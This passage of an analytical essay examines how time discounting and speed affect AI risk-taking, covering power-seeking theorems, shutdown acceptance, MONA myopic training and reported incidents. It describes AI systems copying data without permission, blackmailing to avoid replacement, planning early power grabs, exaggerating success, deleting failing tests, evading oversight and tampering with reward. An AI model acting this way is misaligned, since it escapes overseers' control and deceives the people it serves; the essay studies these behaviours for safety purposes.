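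The most familiar races between machines are in financial trading. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, observes that when opportunities are brief, faster decisions can be worth more than modest gains in accuracy. Sandberg recounts how oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a message about the Yom Kippur War, which had taken place 40 years earlier. Checking the message would have taken too long, and once prices were moving, even a trader who knew the message was about an old war could lose money by ignoring the movement.

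But speed doesn't help if the decisions are too poor. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a trading simulation that gives better prices to quicker agents, and sped up a language model by storing its numbers less precisely. The model earned 23% in a day at 801 milliseconds per decision, 27% at 713, only 13% at 623, and nothing at 558. The test covered two shares on a single day, so the exact optimum means little. They also tested the fighting game *Street Fighter*, where answering in less than 200 milliseconds brought no benefit because the game can't carry out actions any faster.

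Like slow surroundings, rules can end a race for speed. Sandberg notes that regulators can require delays on stock markets to prevent high-frequency trading. A compulsory delay of one calendar day before an irreversible action would give every competitor at k = 1,000 another 2.7 subjective years to think, and everyone else a day to supply evidence or object.

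## When a fast mind would take drastic shortcuts

Suppose an AI research assistant needs a medical database. It can apply for access, which is certain to come through in one calendar month, or copy the data today without permission. If anyone notices the copying, it loses its chance of access for good. More generally, a safe plan delivers a prize worth V after T calendar years, while a shortcut delivers the same prize at once with probability p and otherwise forfeits it.

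A mind that discounts at ρ per subjective year values the safe plan at V · exp(−ρkT) and the shortcut at pV. The size of the prize cancels out, so the mind takes the shortcut if

p > exp(−ρkT)

A mind that discounts by calendar time follows the same rule without the k. The table gives the chance of success that would tempt each mind at k = 1,000 and a discount rate of 3% a year.

| Wait for the safe plan | Calendar discounter | Subjective discounter |
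|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.9997% | 99.7% |
| 1 day | 99.99% | 92% |
| 1 month | 99.75% | 8% |
| 1 year | 97% | about one in ten trillion |

If the alternative is to wait a month, a mind that discounts by calendar time rejects any shortcut that fails more than once in 400 attempts, while a mind that discounts by subjective time accepts one that fails eleven times out of twelve.

A failed shortcut usually brings a further loss on top of forfeiting the prize. If that loss is immediate and as large as the prize, the subjective discounter needs a 54% chance of success instead of 8%, and if it is ten times the prize, 92%. But if the loss comes a month later, the mind discounts it as steeply as the delayed prize, and the required chances fall to 15% and 50%. A penalty that follows a long investigation does little to deter such a mind. The mind has little reason to take the shortcut if it can safely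 sleep through the month, or sell its claim to the prize today for nearly the full price.

### What the mind has to lose

A failed shortcut might also end the mind's existence, for instance because its owner shuts it down. A fast mind that discounts by subjective time has a lot to lose from this, even though next month hardly counts for it. If it runs at k = 1,000, it will live through 83 years of its own time before next month arrives. At a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, a very long life is worth 33 discounted years (1 divided by 0.03) at any speed. For the mind at k = 1,000, about 95% of that value falls within the next five calendar weeks.

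Gambles with its own life are therefore no more attractive to this mind than to a human who expects an equally long life. A gamble that would either double the quality of all its remaining years or kill it is worth taking only if the chance of success is above 50%. If success instead brings an immediate prize worth ten good years, the chance has to be above 77%. Both thresholds are the same at any speed. When the outside world is dangerous, a fast mind has slightly more to lose than a human, because a 1% risk of death per calendar year cuts the human's total from 33 discounted years to 25 but barely changes the total at k = 1,000.

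A calendar discounter at k = 1,000 is far more careful. If its hardware lasts, it has about 33,000 discounted years ahead, so it would risk them for the ten-year prize only if the chance of success were above 99.97%.

The equal stakes keep the mind from being reckless only if it mainly cares about its own life. Suppose the safe plan delivers the prize in one calendar month, and the mind loses both the prize and its life if a shortcut fails. The table shows how likely the shortcut would have to be to succeed for the mind to take it, if the mind discounts by subjective time.

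| Prize, measured in years of the mind's own good life | k = 1 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 79% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 11% |

The more the prize matters compared with the mind's life, the closer the fast mind's threshold gets to 8%. The dangerous case is a mind with an important goal in the outside world that takes calendar time to achieve, such as getting a cure through a clinical trial. The arguments for subjective discounting give little reason to discount a patient's recovery this way. But a designer could introduce the flaw by accident, for example by speeding up an agent without changing its discount per step.

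### Less reason to gather power

Steep discounting would, however, reduce another danger that AI safety researchers have long discussed, which is that AI systems might seek power because it helps with almost any later goal. Suppose a mind at k = 1,000 could take over a second data centre and double its output from next month onwards. If it discounts at 3% per calendar year, the extra output is worth 33 calendar years of its present output. If it discounts at 3% per subjective year, it would give up at most one calendar day of present output to get it.

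Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the idea of power-seeking precise. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best plan for its rewards and its discount factor γ. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts perfectly. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over many possible sets of rewards, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. A state has high power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

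Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay forever has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If the agent can visit the second place for only one step at a time before it has to come back, power falls as the agent becomes more patient, from 2/3 when γ is close to 0 to 7/12 when γ is close to 1. This is because a patient agent gives more weight to the later steps it must spend away from the second place.

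Turner and colleagues then ask which actions are best for most reward functions. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states. An action "tends" to be best if it beats the alternative in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the alternative beats it. One of their theorems shows that keeping more options open tends to be best for every γ, but only if the larger set of possible futures contains an exact copy of the smaller one, which is true in few environments. A second theorem applies much more widely, but only to agents with γ = 1, which care about their long-run average reward. Such an agent tends to avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one of many states where it could end up.

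A small example shows how discounting weakens this tendency. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown now, or spend one month in transit and then settle permanently in whichever of nine states it likes best. The rewards for shutdown, the transit month and the nine states are all random numbers between 0 and 1. If γ is the discount factor per month, the probability that shutdown is the best choice is

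0.5 − 0.4γ

When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent compares only next month's rewards and accepts shutdown in 50% of cases. When γ is 1, shutdown has to be better than nine alternatives, so the agent accepts it in 10% of cases. A discount rate of 3% per calendar year gives a γ of 0.9975, and the agent accepts shutdown in 10% of cases, whatever its speed. At 3% per subjective year and a speedup of k = 1,000, γ is 0.082 and the agent accepts shutdown in 47% of cases.

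Short-sighted agents may still seek power that is useful soon. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) finds that greedier policies might tend to gather short-term power, while policies that remain best as γ approaches 1 might gather long-term power. It also proves that at γ = 1, an agent that can stay where it is loses no power by doing so, because it doesn't discount later rewards. A perfectly patient agent may therefore have a strong reason to want power but no reason to hurry.

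### How much the theorems establish

The theorems describe perfect agents in small, fully visible worlds. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to carry over to trained systems but leave that to later research. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents (with γ close to 1) tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also point out that counting shuffled rewards treats all of them alike, whereas designers try to choose good ones. An agent that tends to end up with many options need not grab power at every step. In one of their examples, the power-seeking action is a detour for most reward functions.

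Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an existential risk needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that very different goals make the same means useful. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a strong enough version. In the example above, an agent that avoids shutdown has only chosen the best of nine other states, which is far less than taking control away from humanity.

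*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that the theorems assume an agent that adds up discounted rewards from separate moments. An agent might instead want to keep a promise or care about the shape of a whole history, and such goals can't be split into rewards for each step. The paper reformulates the idea in general decision theory and concludes that power, under several definitions, is still a convergent goal to some degree. If so, power-seeking doesn't require a discount factor.

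Another critic, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, argues that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards certain choices without guaranteeing them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that humans who can override an AI system are an obstacle to whatever goal it has, so no assumption about the distribution of goals is necessary. But it concedes that predicting behaviour requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction. Discounting helps determine that size, since the human override may matter a great deal to a patient agent but hardly at all to one that expects to finish its task this afternoon.

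### Short-sighted AI as a safety measure

If patience gives an agent reasons to seek power or plan elaborate deceptions, developers might train AI systems to be short-sighted. *MONA* (2025) proposes a way to do this called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program that has to pass them. If training rewards the first step for the final score, the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to pass. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests comes only from an overseer, who looks ahead and judges how useful they are likely to be. The agent therefore gains nothing in training from preparing a trick that pays off in the next step.

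A MONA agent is short-sighted in a safer way than a mind that steeply discounts a distant prize, because such a mind still wants the prize and may gamble to get it sooner. If an overseer gives a MONA agent a reward of 0.9 for applying for access to the database and 0.2 for copying the data, the agent does better to apply, however long the application takes. The method's safety then depends on the overseer recognising bad shortcuts and disapproving of them.

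*MONA* also explains why the method offers no guarantee. An agent that looks M steps ahead can still carry out a cheat that takes more than M steps if the opening moves happen to earn a good reward by themselves, because it then only has to plan the remaining steps. The paper considers this very unlikely in practice, since long cheats that produce good-looking results are hard to find without planning. Increasing M trades safety for performance, but imperfectly, because in some environments looking further ahead doesn't increase reward until the agent can see all the way to the end.

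The loss of performance may be large. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that MONA can prevent cheating over several steps in agents built on language models, but warns that a naive version might produce agents that cannot plan for the long term. Many tasks that users want AI systems to do require long-term planning. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly says that technical methods for getting agents to accept shutdown reduce performance considerably. It also argues that the shutdown problem does not support fears of an existential risk without more assumptions and evidence.

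A horizon measured in steps covers less wall-clock time when the agent acts faster, and may become too short for useful work in the outside world. If the developer fixes the horizon at 100 minutes, an agent that speeds up from one step per minute to 1,000 has time for 100,000 steps instead of 100, and can cheat in far more elaborate ways. For safety, developers should probably measure the horizon in steps and make the overseer responsible for anything that takes longer.

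### An AI that expects to be replaced

Even an AI system that doesn't discount the future may act early if it expects its developers to replace it. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI that hides goals its developers would not approve of and plans to seize power once it is powerful enough to be sure of success. While it waits, further training could change its goals or a newer system could take its place, so it might make its attempt while its chances are still poor. If so, the first attempts would come from weaker systems than people expect, and might be easier to stop.

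The hazard rate for replacement follows the developers' calendar. If developers replace the AI at a rate of λ per calendar year, the probability that it is still in place after T years is exp(−λT). If it would be sure to succeed at that point, it should act early if its present chance of success is higher than exp(−λT). The AI's speed doesn't appear in the formula. The table assumes λ = 2, which means that replacement comes after six months on average.

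| Wait until success is certain | If no successor shares its goals | If half of successors share its goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 92% |
| 1 year | 14% | 57% |

An AI has less reason to gamble if it expects its successors to pursue the same goals. But if it knows it will be gone before the safe plan succeeds, and has no hope of a like-minded successor, then given its goals it should take any chance of success, however small.

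Speed can relieve this pressure if the AI mainly needs time to think. A plan that takes 83 subjective years of work is hopeless at human speed if replacement is expected in six months. At k = 1,000, the plan takes one calendar month, and the AI has an 85% chance of finishing. But developers with equally fast AI assistants might build successors sooner. If a replacement came every two weeks on average, the chance of finishing would fall to 11%. An AI in that position might hurry even if it had no time preference, and making it more patient wouldn't remove its reason to act early.

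Some laboratory tests have put a model in roughly this situation. In one, described in Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant at a fictional company, learned that it would soon be replaced, and planned to blackmail an executive. Anthropic's researchers found that a pattern of activity inside the model, which they labelled "desperation", rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely.

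Training explains the blackmail better than expected replacement does, though both fit the story. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says that newer models no longer behave this way. If the model had been right that it had to act immediately, more capable models should have reached the same conclusion. However, their good behaviour isn't conclusive evidence, because they might have recognised a famous test. Later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog concern models that act against a user's instructions for other reasons, such as protecting another model.

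### Why current agents cut corners

Today's AI agents take shortcuts that their users would not approve of. If discounting is the cause, agents should take more shortcuts as the permitted route gets slower. An experimenter could test this by granting permission after a minute, an hour or a day and keeping everything else the same. If the cause is pressure from the task, agents should take more shortcuts when success gets harder or failure has worse consequences, even if no route involves a wait. If the cause is training, models trained differently should behave differently in the same situation.

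*EAIR* (2026) tested ten models as teams of customer-service agents that shared a $40 compensation budget for a simulated quarter. Each agent could approve payments of up to $20 on its own. In half of the 60 runs, the agents were under mild pressure to meet performance targets. The other half added stronger wording, worse consequences on a dashboard and warnings from a manager.

| | Mild pressure | Strong pressure |
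|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the budget through individually permitted payments | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| Average total payments | $62.83 | $71.96 |
| Success at meeting service targets | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Pressure seems to have made overspending somewhat more common, but agents broke the budget in most runs even without it. The extra spending didn't improve service. The agents could see the shared limit but failed to apply it to the next payment, so poor coordination explains much of the result. Discounting explains little, because waiting would not have made another payment fit within the same quarter's budget.

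Deadlines and small budgets create similar pressure. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that when such limits make a task hard to complete within the rules, even well-meaning agents put the task first and justify breaking the rules as a necessary compromise for the user. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) adds that pressure builds up during a task, so two agents running on the same model can face very different pressure. It does not regard this pressure as a psychological state. An agent may still reason fluently and know the rules, yet begin to reinterpret them so that it can keep making progress. On this account, an agent with no time preference would also cut corners if the permitted route could no longer succeed before the deadline.

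Running an agent faster makes a deadline set in minutes less pressing, because the agent can reason more before time runs out. It doesn't relax a limit on tokens or on context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Discounting does contribute directly when training penalises every token, which, as noted earlier, can teach a model to give up early.

*PropensityBench* (2025) separates deadlines from other pressures. It sends agents six kinds of messages, including some about time and some that threaten the agent's own operation. The messages about time also vary. For example, some describe how near the deadline is, and others describe the harm a delay would cause. This difference matters because a warning of harm gives even a perfectly patient agent a reason to hurry. An agent that responded only to such warnings would be weighing opportunity cost. To show discounting, it would have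 to cut corners merely because a result would come later.

Agents also cut corners in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of exaggerated success, and around 2% contained a severe case of evading oversight. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. The agent avoided admitting a failure, which is consistent with pressure to complete the task or with training that rewards the appearance of completion. We can't tell from these observational data which explanation is right.

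Stronger evidence about causes comes from incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed happened in tests built by an outside evaluation partner, where the models were told they had no internet access but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records confirmed four such incidents and found no others as severe.

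Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a preliminary diagnosis of the summer's incidents. The models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic calls this willingness "recklessness". The models were trying to solve the challenge, and nothing in the diagnosis suggests that they were impatient, in the sense of preferring a quick success to a later one. Anthropic also advises testers to check that every challenge is solvable, because agents that find the intended route blocked often look for another.

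To test whether training was part of the cause, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations of similar incidents, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attacked other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. In the same simulations, the model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models all misbehaved less. Only the training differed between the before and after versions, so the comparison shows that rewarding cheating can produce drastic shortcuts without any change in the model's speed or in how long it has to wait. It doesn't show how much this contributed to the real incidents, and Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause.

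Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts further cases into four groups: Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data, or got around the limits of a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the summer's incidents.

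Discounting is a poor explanation for most of these cases. A fee or password requirement will still be there an hour later, so an agent that stops at it fails the task, however patient it is. Pressure to complete the task explains why the agent looked for a way around the requirement, and gaps in training help explain why it took one. Syzov, in a Ukrainian news report titled *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (2026), notes that Anthropic considers its own alignment training not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents.
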